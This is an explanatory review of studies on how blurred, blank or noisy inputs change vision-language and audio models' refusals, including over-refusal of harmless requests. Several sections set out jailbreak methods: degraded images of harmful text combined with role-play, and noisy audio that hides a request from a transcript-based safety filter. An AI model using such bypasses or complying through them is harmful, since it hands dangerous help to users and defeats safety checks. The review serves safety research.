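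Most of the changes made models refuse more, typically by 5 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70% of the harmful-text images in their original form and 82% of those with noisy backgrounds, so it moved towards failing closed when the image got worse. Ren and colleagues suspect that its training included noisy images designed as attacks, which would have taught it to treat noise as a warning sign, but they didn't test this.

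Describing a picture is a harmless task even when the picture contains something harmful, and refusing can leave a user without help when, for example, a friend has posted a worrying message. Ren and colleagues count such refusals as over-refusal. Their ideal reply describes the image and warns about the harmful part without spreading it. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, gave such a reply for only 12.9% of the harmful images.

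The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families were much steadier, and their rates moved by less than 5 points on average. That may be partly because they rarely refused to begin with. GPT-5 declined only 2.8% of the harmful-text images, so its refusal rate could hardly fall. A developer can learn little from this kind of stability about a model that refuses often. These families also weren't steady under every change. When the text was in Chinese, the share of harmful-text images that GPT-5-Nano simply described fell from 86% to 62%.

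### Harmful requests that are hard to read

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can stop refusing before they stop reading. Ten models were given harmful requests, either as plain text or as images of text, and scored on how often they complied. All ten complied more often with degraded but still legible images than with plain text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 0% to 43%, although it read 92% of the characters correctly when asked to transcribe them. Qwen3-VL-32B's compliance rose from 37% to 86%, although it read 95% correctly.

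Some models' compliance barely changed. Intern-S1 complied with 91% of the requests in plain text and 95% in degraded images, but its rate was already too high to rise much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 47.5% to 57.5%.

Comparing a text request with a degraded image of it mixes two changes, moving the request into an image and degrading that image. Even an empty image can change a model's refusals, so the first change could matter too. For two models, Song and colleagues also report results for sharp images, which make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. The main requests were wrapped in role-play, a common way to coax a model into complying, and the same comparison shows how much the role-play contributed.

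| Model and type of request | Complied, plain text | Complied, sharp image | Complied, degraded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, with role-play | 17% | 5% | 47% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, without role-play | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with role-play | 31% | 35% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, without role-play | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Both models complied more with degraded images than with sharp ones in every row, so degradation has an effect of its own. But it raised compliance by 32 to 42 points with role-play and by only 6 to 9 points without it. The smaller figures apply to someone who photographs a page badly, and the larger ones to people trying to get round a refusal.

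The ten headline figures are also worst cases, because Song and colleagues picked the level of damage at which each model complied most often. With 770 requests at each level, a rise from 0% to 43% can't be due to chance, but a typical poor image may have far less effect. They also counted a reply as compliant if it went along with an obviously harmful request without giving usable detail, so the figures may overstate how much practical help the models gave. The newest of the ten models date from autumn 2025, so all are more than a year old as of December 2026, and later models may do better or worse.

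At the heaviest levels of damage, compliance fell to almost nothing because the models could no longer read the requests. This protection is accidental, since the models hadn't recognised any danger and would fail on harmless requests too. Some systems lack even this protection. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) reports that everyday blur and compression did not stop programs that turn pictures into 3D shapes from reproducing hazardous ones.

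The main comparison also leaves out harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models' refusal threshold moved or the models got worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Telling these apart would require a matching set of harmless requests, degraded in the same way.

### Why refusal might fail first

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. To look for an explanation inside the models, Song and colleagues trained a small classifier for each layer to tell harmful texts from harmless ones using only that layer's numbers. They then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to images of harmful requests. The classifiers identified sharp images as harmful in the early layers, but identified degraded images as harmful only in deeper layers.

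Earlier research had found much of the machinery for refusal in the early layers. Song and colleagues therefore propose that the signs of harm emerge too late to trigger a refusal. They call the underlying problem "cognitive overload", meaning that deciphering the text crowds out checking it.

Overload is a guess at what causes the measured delay. A network of this kind does the same amount of computation per pass on a blurred patch as on a sharp one, so it is unclear what resource would run short. Another possible cause was input length, because a low-resolution image takes up less of the sequence. Song and colleagues ruled this out by giving the degraded images as much of the sequence as the sharp ones, and Qwen3-VL still complied 69% of the time.

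A simpler explanation is that safety training mostly uses clean inputs, so models refuse less reliably when inputs are damaged. Song and colleagues argue against this because degraded and sharp images land close together on a two-dimensional map of the model's internal states. But such maps discard most of the detail, so two inputs could be close together on one and still differ in whatever triggers a refusal. The Robust-VLGuard results fit the simpler explanation quite well, since adding noise during training removed most of noise's effect in two of three models. However, that work used older models and a different measure of safety, and nobody has run the same retraining on the models that Song and colleagues tested.

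*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found the opposite problem, that a model can read an image well and still not answer questions about it. Gupta and Chakraborty asked three open models questions about undamaged photos, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. On a set of everyday questions, the cautious instructions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions from 0% to 32%.

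Gupta and Chakraborty then altered the model's internal numbers to weaken the pattern associated with abstaining. Abstentions on the everyday questions fell from 32% to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. Most of the answers the model had withheld were correct, which supports their view that caution was suppressing good answers.

Their own figures for another test don't fit this view nearly as well. On POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture, the same alteration cut abstentions from 56% to 1%, while correct answers rose from 41% to 68% and wrong ones from 3% to 33%. About half of the recovered answers were wrong, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so the cautious instructions had mostly been preventing guesses on that test.

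The alteration worked best in the late layers, which fits poorly with the idea that refusal depends on the early ones. If late layers also govern the refusal of harmful requests, a sign of harm that emerges there might still trigger a refusal. But abstaining from a question about a photo may well depend on different parts of the network than refusing a dangerous request does.

### Transcribe, then judge, then answer

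Song and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on which explanation is right. They instruct the model to write out the text in the image, then judge whether that text is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. The model therefore judges clean text, the kind of input on which these models refuse most reliably. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL's compliance with harmful requests in degraded images fell from 67% to 4%.

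To check whether models now refuse too much, Song and colleagues tested three models on 300 harmless questions about documents and found no false refusals. The answers also got more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36. But these questions are a fairly easy test of over-refusal, because ordinary documents give a model little reason to refuse. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about poisons from someone writing a crime novel.

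However, replies are about twice as long (102% longer on average), so users wait longer and the developer pays for more computation. That seems a minor drawback for a photographed letter, but replies may be too slow for live video.

The transcription step could also help the system decide whether to guess or ask. A model that has to write out the label on a pill bottle could mark the characters it can't read, and the system could use those marks as a clear signal to ask for another photo. In the version that Song and colleagues tested, the judging step only checks whether the text is harmful, so it doesn't catch a transcription that is harmless but wrong.

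### When the danger is in the picture

In all of these refusal tests, the harmful part was written down. In other cases, the typed request is innocent and the hazard is in the scene. Suppose someone asks what they could add to a bucket of cleaning fluid to make it stronger, and the photo shows a bottle of bleach beside the bucket. A good reply would warn against mixing bleach with acids or ammonia. If blur hides the label, the model has only a harmless question about cleaning to work from. It can't keep refusing after it stops being able to read the image, because the blur removed the only evidence of danger, so the system fails open with a reply that looks normal.

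*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes a test built from everyday situations like this, in which the text deliberately doesn't reveal the danger. When the researchers removed the images, the most extreme degradation possible, performance fell, most of all on the unsafe cases. They also tried replacing each image with a written caption, but two of three models did no better and the third gained less than 5%, because the danger often lay in a small visual detail that the caption left out. This makes the three-step remedy hard to extend from text to scenes, since a model can copy out a sentence in full but a description of a kitchen always omits something.

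Even a sharp image doesn't guarantee a safe reply. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model error. In one example, a user wants to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", but the photo suggests that the friend may not be able to. The model misses the clue and writes a cheerful invitation. In another, the user's challenge is to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours, and the model clearly recognises this but doesn't connect it with any danger to health. Blur would make the first kind of error more common, but a better photo wouldn't prevent the second.

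Tests that blur such scenes and then question a chat assistant about them are hard to find. The nearest equivalents come from driving, where the hazard is almost always in the scene. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports a vehicle test in which degraded images cut a vision-only system's awareness of hazards to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a system that combined vision with sound stayed above 0.87. However, an earlier sound-based detector, used for comparison, raised 350 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, although it detected every hidden vehicle before it came into view.

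Recent general-purpose models have trouble with road hazards even when the video is undamaged. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) compared six frontier models with people who watched the same frames of real driving footage. All six were less reliable than the average person at telling the moment a hazard began from the moments leading up to it. Any errors caused by blur would add to these.

The driving studies show how someone could build the missing test for assistants. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) scores how closely a road image matches descriptions of hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and of clear roads, and tracks how that score shifts under fog, blur, low light and lower resolution. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) controls where the damage falls by applying glare and obstructions only to the front camera, where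 the hazard is visible. It also separates damage that lasts through the whole clip from damage that appears suddenly in the latest frame. A similar test with the bucket would blur the bleach label in one photo and an equally large patch of wall in another.

A fair test would also need the same scene without the hazard, to check that the warning depends on the danger and not on the blur. *Same Clip, Different Moment* tried this by editing the dangerous road user out of the footage, but this was difficult to do cleanly. A human observer still gave warnings in 19 of the edited clips, and the car was still visible in 13 of those.

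## Why does even a blank image change what a model refuses?

A blank image is an extreme case of a degraded input because the image channel is present but carries no information. If the typed request doesn't mention a picture, attaching a blank one shouldn't affect whether a model refuses.

Adding a blank image often changes what a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues gave 17 open vision-language models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful requests. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white image. Five of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their thinking before they answer. The team tested these five with the mode off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

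### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The refusal threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. The table gives six of them, including two retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B called Clean and Mixed. The last column is the change in the criterion c, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means more refusals.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only → blank image | Harmful requests refused, text only → blank image | Threshold shift |
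|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | +0.69 |
| Mixed LLaVA | 56.8% → 71.9% | 87.2% → 95.4% | +0.48 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | −0.29 |
| Clean LLaVA | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | −0.95 |

With a blank image attached, Qwen3-VL-2B had the largest rise in refusals of harmless requests, and Clean LLaVA had the largest fall in refusals of harmful ones. But both rises and falls in refusals can be improvements. Gemma-3-12B refused more of the harmful requests, and MiMo-VL almost stopped refusing harmless ones.

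Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly in 14 settings, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction, as expected if the threshold had shifted. But d′, which measures how well a model tells the two groups apart, also fell in eight of the 22 settings. In the worst case, Pixtral-12B, refusals of harmful requests halved while refusals of harmless ones hardly changed. The blank image therefore mostly made the model worse at recognising harm, although Zhang and colleagues count Pixtral-12B among the looser settings.

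In some settings, refusals changed in ways a user would notice even though the threshold did not clearly shift. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B refused 81% of the harmless requests as text and 71% with the blank image. It refused nearly 99% of the harmful requests either way, and the threshold is hard to estimate when rates are that close to 100%.

The three largest models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, shifted by at most 0.13 in either direction. The effect may therefore be weaker in bigger models, but three models are too few to be sure. Zhang and colleagues tested no commercial models that run only on their developers' servers.

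### Any picture will do

Whether the image was blank mattered very little. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one everyday photograph, and then with twenty in rotation. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from the single photo correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image, and the shifts from the twenty photos correlated at 0.93. One exception was Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by 0.64 with the blank image but only 0.12 with the twenty photos.

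Size didn't matter much either. In 11 of the 12 settings that allowed a smaller blank image, the smaller image produced at least 77% of the standard image's effect.

An image also makes the input longer, which could change refusals by itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral filler text that took up the same amount of the sequence. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the image moved the threshold by 0.74 in this run, while the filler moved it by almost nothing. Of the 15 settings with filler results and a clear image effect, 11 showed a much smaller effect from the filler than from the image, or an effect in the opposite direction. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more, so length alone could be the cause.

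### The image acts on the final decision

In these models, each position in the input or answer can draw only on what came before it. In 19 settings the image followed the request, so the model's internal representation of the request was identical with and without the image. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19. The image must therefore have acted on later positions, which are the user's end-of-turn markers and the model's answer.

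Zhang and colleagues then kept the image but blocked all later positions from drawing on it. MiMo-VL with reasoning off had refused 94% of harmful requests as text and 68% with the image. It refused 96% with the image blocked. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had refused 46 of 100 harmless requests as text and 82 with the image. It refused 55 with the image blocked. Blocking removed part of the effect in both LLaVA versions, and the result for a fifth model was unclear.

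Earlier researchers had found a pattern at the last input position of text models that separates the requests a model will refuse from those it will answer. In three of the five models, the image had shifted this pattern before the model wrote a word, in the direction that matched the change in refusals. In the other two, refusals changed but the pattern did not, so the image must affect the decision in some other way.

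The most direct test used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 100 harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues measured the average change that the blank image caused in the model's internal numbers at the last input position. Adding that change to requests with no image raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with the image cut them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Altering this one position therefore reproduced about half of the image's effect, though only in one model and only for harmless requests.

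### The study that found the opposite

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models and concluded that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues quote that sentence and call it incorrect, but they leave out its opening words, which limit the claim to a particular set of harmful requests. Li and colleagues kept only the 472 requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text.

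The two studies have several models in common, and both tried a blank white image:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, Zhang and colleagues | Harmful requests refused, Li and colleagues | Harmless requests refused, Zhang and colleagues | Harmless requests refused, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 85.6% → 95.6% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 6.1% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9% → 98.5% | 97.0% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | 2.0% → 5.3% |
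| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1% → 97.9% | 97.8% → 97.0% | 40.6% → 42.5% | 1.1% → 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% → 89.6% | 92.3% → 91.2% | 31.5% → 27.8% | 3.0% → 3.3% |

The two papers' results on harmful requests are close, and almost identical for Qwen3-VL-8B. The big difference is that Li and colleagues' harmless requests were ordinary questions that models nearly always answer, while Zhang and colleagues used ones that sound risky. Moving the refusal threshold mostly affects requests near it, and Li and colleagues' set contains few of those.

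The shift appears in both sets of data. Calculating c from Li and colleagues' rates gives a shift of about 0.58 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.73 and 0.52 in the other study. Li and colleagues themselves describe Qwen3-VL-2B as an exception because any image makes it stricter.

So the data conflict much less than the conclusions do. It is fair to say that refusal depends "primarily" on the text when a request is plainly harmful or plainly innocent, but an image can matter a great deal when the request is borderline, as many questions about medicines are.

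Li and colleagues also looked for neurons (individual numbers that a network computes) that cause refusals. They found an average of 88 per model that respond to harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling these cut refusals of harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The same search using harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those changed refusals by about one point. This is compatible with the blank-image results, because a model could have a single refusal mechanism, learned mainly from text, that an image makes easier or harder to trigger.

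Gemma-4-31B refused 2% of Li and colleagues' harmless questions as text alone, 5% with a blank image and 19% with an unrelated everyday photo. Several other models showed a similar gap between the photo and the blank image, which conflicts with the finding that the two have about the same effect. Perhaps the models took the questions to be about the photos and said they couldn't answer, and the judge counted those replies as refusals.

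### Off the training ground

Developers usually build vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a language model that has already had safety training on text. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier explanation based on this process. It argues that adding an image moves the model's internal state away from the states in which it learned to refuse.

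One study tested three models built on Vicuna, an older open language model. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave unsafe answers to a set of malicious requests 2% of the time with text alone, 57% with a blank image and 62% with the original photos, which were harmless and not needed to answer the requests. On a two-dimensional map of the model's internal states, inputs with and without images formed separate clusters.

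The correction measures how a meaningless image changes the model's internal state, then reverses that change for every input with an image, without retraining. When the change was measured separately for each request, unsafe answers to the original inputs fell from 62% to 3%, and scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points each.

The correction is sensitive to its settings, however. If it is too strong, the model becomes too cautious to be useful. When Liu and colleagues corrected only the middle layers (5 to 24 of 32), LLaVA gave unsafe answers 17% of the time, compared with 4% when they corrected every layer.

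Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically, in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, that images push a model's internal state towards the region it associates with safe requests. They trained a simple classifier on that internal state to separate safe from unsafe text, then applied it to requests with images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it labelled 71% of the unsafe requests as safe. Blank images also pushed the state in the "safe" direction.

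Their narrower correction compares the image with a written caption of it and removes only the part of the difference that lies along the line from unsafe to safe, so the model should still be able to use the picture. On a test that presents harmful instructions as images of text, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 62% to 9%. On a broader test with harmful text in images, the rate fell only from 69% to 40%.

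A rival view is that the model recognises the harm but fails to act on it, which *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) calls "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse". The finding that an image placed after the request can still change whether the model refuses fits this view fairly well, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the model's judgment of harm also changes.

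### Can this account explain both directions?

The claim that images make requests look safer doesn't hold in general, because the blank image made models stricter in ten of Zhang and colleagues' settings. The earlier researchers were unlikely to notice this. Liu and colleagues measured safety only on harmful requests. Zou and colleagues also checked for false alarms and found that their correction added at most 1.6 points, but their harmless examples were everyday questions about pictures, which are a poor test of over-refusal.

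The broader claim, that an image makes the input unfamiliar to the model, holds up better because it is consistent with refusals either rising or falling, but this also makes it a weaker explanation. Which way refusals move would depend on any later training with images, and there is some evidence for this.

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra safety training on VLGuard, a set of harmful and harmless examples with images. The retrained model refused 18% of a set of safe instructions when they came as text alone, 33% when they came with a relevant photo and 42% when they came with a white image. Its rate of proper responses to the instructions with their photos fell from 99% before the training to 64% after it. Ding and colleagues attribute this to VLGuard's replies to unsafe examples, which are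 mostly curt refusals beginning "I'm sorry". A model trained on these replies could learn to associate images with refusing.

When Ding and colleagues rewrote those replies to explain the danger, proper responses to the safe instructions rose to 91%. But where the photo made the same kind of instruction unsafe, correct responses fell from 62% to 23%, because much of the apparent safety had come from refusing almost anything with a picture.

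The two LLaVA versions are the closest thing to a controlled experiment. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) made both in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They removed training examples that a classifier had flagged as harmful to make the Clean version, and added about 3,000 VLGuard examples to make the Mixed version. The blank image makes Clean refuse much less and Mixed refuse more, so a fairly small change in the training data appears to have reversed the image's effect.

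But training can't be the whole explanation, because turning reasoning on or off can reverse the effect without any retraining. The blank image makes InternVL3.5-8B looser with reasoning off (−0.26) and slightly stricter with reasoning on (+0.15). MiMo-VL, however, becomes looser in both modes. Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain why a given model becomes looser or stricter.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections, including simplified versions of the two from 2025, on five open models and found that none was best everywhere. Subtracting the average shift that a harmless image causes raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 16% to 62%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. But the shift in one model was almost unrelated to the shift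 in another, and a correction taken from one didn't work in the other.

Those gains also depend heavily on how one counts refusals. Yin and colleagues mainly looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, and by this measure the correction raised refusals by 41 points on average. When a language model judged the replies instead, the gain was only 8 points, because the judge already counted most of the uncorrected replies as refusals. They also tested only requests that the models refused as text, so they could detect images reducing refusals but not increasing them.

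If images make a model stricter, the same kind of correction should reduce refusals, and it did when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the image's effect from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The correction moves a model back towards the way it treats text, but whether this makes it safer depends on the model.

### Two models that look the same in text

Qwen3-VL-8B comes in an Instruct edition and a Thinking edition, which always reasons before it answers. A developer who compared them on text alone would find almost no difference in refusals:

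| Edition | Harmless requests refused, text only | Harmful requests refused, text only | Harmless requests refused, blank image | Harmful requests refused, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 50.3% | 96.9% | 77.6% | 98.5% |
| Thinking | 50.8% | 97.5% | 27.8% | 93.4% |

With a blank image, the Instruct edition moves towards failing closed and the Thinking edition towards failing open. These shifts seem to be unintended results of how each edition was trained, and a text-only test can't reveal them.

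If people with harmful aims attached pictures more often, the presence of a picture would be evidence of a harmful aim, and every model would have a good reason to become stricter. That would not justify becoming looser, as seven settings did.

A developer can easily check whether a blank image makes a model refuse more or less by running a set of harmful requests and a set of risky-sounding harmless ones with and without the image, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If only the refusal threshold has moved, different standing instructions for requests with images might move it back, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that such instructions mostly affect the threshold. Changing the instructions wouldn't help much with a model like Pixtral-12B, which got worse at recognising harm.

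The developer also has to decide what the software sends when a camera fails. With an everyday photo attached, the Instruct edition refuses 79% of the harmless requests, about the same as with a blank image. If the software replaces a lost picture with a white frame, the model should therefore refuse about as often as before. If the software sends only the text, refusals of these requests could drop to 50% just as the assistant loses its view of the scene. The Thinking edition would instead refuse more of them. These figures come from single requests, and a model might behave differently partway through a conversation.

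Another option is to send the blank frame and tell the model to ignore it, which loses no information when the frame is empty. Yin and colleagues tried a similar instruction with images designed as attacks. It worked better than the internal corrections on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but made almost no difference on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

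## What happens to safety judgments when audio is noisy or cuts out?

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o, a model that takes in speech directly, behaved less safely with low-quality recordings, background noise and echoes. The same happened when a sound interrupted the model while it was speaking. OpenAI published no measurements of these effects.

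With clean speech, refusals carried over well from text. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech, and the model scored 0.93 for avoiding unsafe replies, compared with 0.95 for text. For avoiding needless refusals, it scored 0.82 for speech and 0.81 for text. But the speech was synthetic, and OpenAI warned that it might not represent background noise or people talking over each other, so the scores may not hold in those conditions.

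Later documents for voice models add little. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers models that can listen and speak at the same time. Testers whom OpenAI asked to provoke unsafe replies also tried "audio-specific perturbations", but the card has no scores by audio quality. Its main tests use recordings from real users, which presumably contain some noise. On requests about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 and the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74. However, OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older models had handled badly, which partly explains their low scores. OpenAI also transcribed the recordings before generating replies and doesn't say whether the models heard the original audio. If they received only transcripts, they weren't exposed to the noise.

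In its model card for the voice model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* warns that its live translation model may not ignore all background audio, but the warning concerns translation quality.

### When the filter gets only a transcript

OpenAI describes a safety filter for GPT-4o that transcribes what the user says and what the model replies, then runs a classifier on both transcripts. The model itself processes the audio directly, so noise can cause transcription errors that affect the filter but not the model.

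Suppose someone asks, with a tap running in the background, how to hide sleeping tablets in a friend's drink. If the transcriber turns "sleeping" into "sweetening", the filter gets a harmless question about sweetener. The model may still interpret the audio correctly, and then only its training to refuse can prevent it from answering.

Assistants that transcribe speech first and pass on only the text don't have this gap, provided the filter and the model get the same transcript. A transcription error that hides the request from the filter also hides it from the model, so the model answers the misheard question about sweetener.

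Checking the model's reply catches some harmful requests that the filter misses in noisy audio, because the model speaks in a clear synthetic voice that is easy to transcribe. Detailed instructions for drugging someone would probably trigger the filter even if the question had not. A reply like "yes, two is fine" probably wouldn't, because the harm depends on what the user asked.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a few transcription errors can affect safety judgments. They made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless spoken conversations, each with one turn rewritten to be unsafe at one of five levels of severity. Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, scored the conversations for safety from 0 to 1, using either the correct script or a transcript by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

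In the table, detection is how far the average safety score falls from safe to unsafe conversations, at the severity level where it falls least. Ranking is the share of pairs of severity levels that the model put in the right order.

| Source of the text | Word errors in unsafe turns | Detection | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct script | none | 0.457 | 0.941 |
| Whisper-Large | 1.95% | 0.282 | 0.924 |
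| Whisper-Base | 5.27% | 0.288 | 0.918 |

Transcription errors in about one word in fifty made unsafe conversations stand out 38% less. Whisper-Base made more than twice as many errors as Whisper-Large but had no larger effect. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a safety judgment often rests on a few words, so it matters which words the transcriber gets wrong. Both models also made more errors in the unsafe turns than in the safe ones.

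Llama 3.1 is a general model, and a dedicated filter might lose more or less than it did. The detection scores also seem unstable. Qwen2-Audio, another judge in the study, scored 0.229 with correct transcripts in the main evaluation but −0.015 in a second comparison. One model appeared to improve when it got Whisper's transcripts. All the speech in this test was clear, though, and a noisy kitchen would cause far more errors.

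Giving the judge the sound as well as the transcript only partly made up for transcription errors. When Whisper-Large transcripts replaced the correct ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking score fell from 1.0 to 0.4 with text alone and to 0.8 with the sound added. Its detection score fell to 0.015 either way.

### Hearing a cue without acting on it

Even a perfect transcript leaves out who is speaking and who else is in the room. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio language models use this information, running 22 tasks in English and Chinese on eight model versions. Some tasks contain risky words, while in the rest only the voice or the background gives a reason to respond differently. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home.

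When the risk was in the words, models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, which agrees with OpenAI's result. Varying the speech also made little difference. In English, GPT-4o-Audio refused 97.0% of harmful requests in clean speech and 97.3% in speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and backgrounds.

However, this was not a test of bad audio. Wang and colleagues added background sound to only 30% of the varied clips, at less than half the amplitude of the voice. They also discarded any clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong, which removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English clips. The test therefore left out some of the speech that a real system is most likely to mishear.

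Protection of passwords and card numbers carried over from text to speech much less well. When users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, format or save these details, it disclosed them in 24% of cases in text and 78% in clean speech. Changing the input channel altered the model's behaviour for the same request, as it did with the blank images.

The largest failures came when the words were harmless. In one task, a user raises a private matter, such as a pregnancy or a medical diagnosis, while other people are audible nearby. A good reply warns the user or suggests waiting. When asked directly, GPT-4o-Audio noticed background speech in 57.5% of cases, but it acted on it in only 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro noticed it in 91.5% and acted on it in 94.3%, mostly by giving a warning and then answering. (The two figures come from separate questions, so the second can be higher.)

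Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with other cues. Wang and colleagues also wrote the cue into the request, for example by adding "The speaker is a child", to see whether the model knew how to respond:

| Cue | Gemini 3 Pro recognised it when asked | Safe response, cue only in the sound | Safe response, cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
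| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Other people within earshot | 91.5% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell that a child was speaking, and it usually responded safely when the text mentioned a child. But it responded safely to the voice alone less than half the time, and failure to hear the child explains only a small part of this. Qwen3-Omni recognised 90.0% of the children's voices but responded safely to only 0.5% of them. With anger, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 32% even when the text stated the cue. The model apparently doesn't treat anger as a reason to calm someone down before explaining how to use a sharp knife, and not everyone would agree that it should.

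The scores probably understate how cautious the models were, because a careful reply got no credit unless it named the cue. Other parts of the design made the test easier, since the cues were deliberately obvious and every model was reminded that voices and background sounds might matter. Most of the speech was synthetic, but repeating several tasks with human recordings changed the average scores by at most 3.2 points.

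One task included harmless cases for comparison. Models judged whether recordings with either offensive or ordinary backgrounds were suitable. They rejected 46.9% of the offensive ones and 9.2% of the ordinary ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.25 and a bias (c) of about 0.7, so the models could partly tell the two apart but leaned towards accepting recordings.

### When the background is reassuring

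Background sound can also show that an alarming request is harmless. A question about the quickest way to break a neck is much less worrying over the noise of a farmyard at slaughter time. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 50 scenes, from settings such as kitchens, farms and emergencies, with ten harmful-sounding requests. Human annotators judged 92% of a sample of these requests harmful when they heard only the voice, and 95% harmless when they also heard the background.

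The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the requests with their backgrounds. Yang and colleagues also played the requests without any background and counted those versions as harmful. They published a score that combines the two refusal rates, from which the rate for the harmful versions can be calculated:

| Model | Voice alone (harmful), refused | With background (harmless), refused | d′ |
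|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% | 1.89 |
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% | 1.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6% | 43.8% | 0.30 |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% | −0.03 |

GPT-Audio refused both versions about equally often, so the background seems to have had no overall effect on its decisions. Moving its refusal threshold therefore wouldn't help.

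Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio appear to do much better, but this may not be because they identified the scenes correctly. Any added noise might make a model refuse less, for example by making the words harder to make out. In VoxSafeBench, Kimi-Audio correctly identified whether another person was speaking in the background only 35% of the time, so it seems unlikely that it used background sound skilfully here. Playing the same requests over unrelated traffic noise would help show whether the scenes or noise alone reduced refusals.

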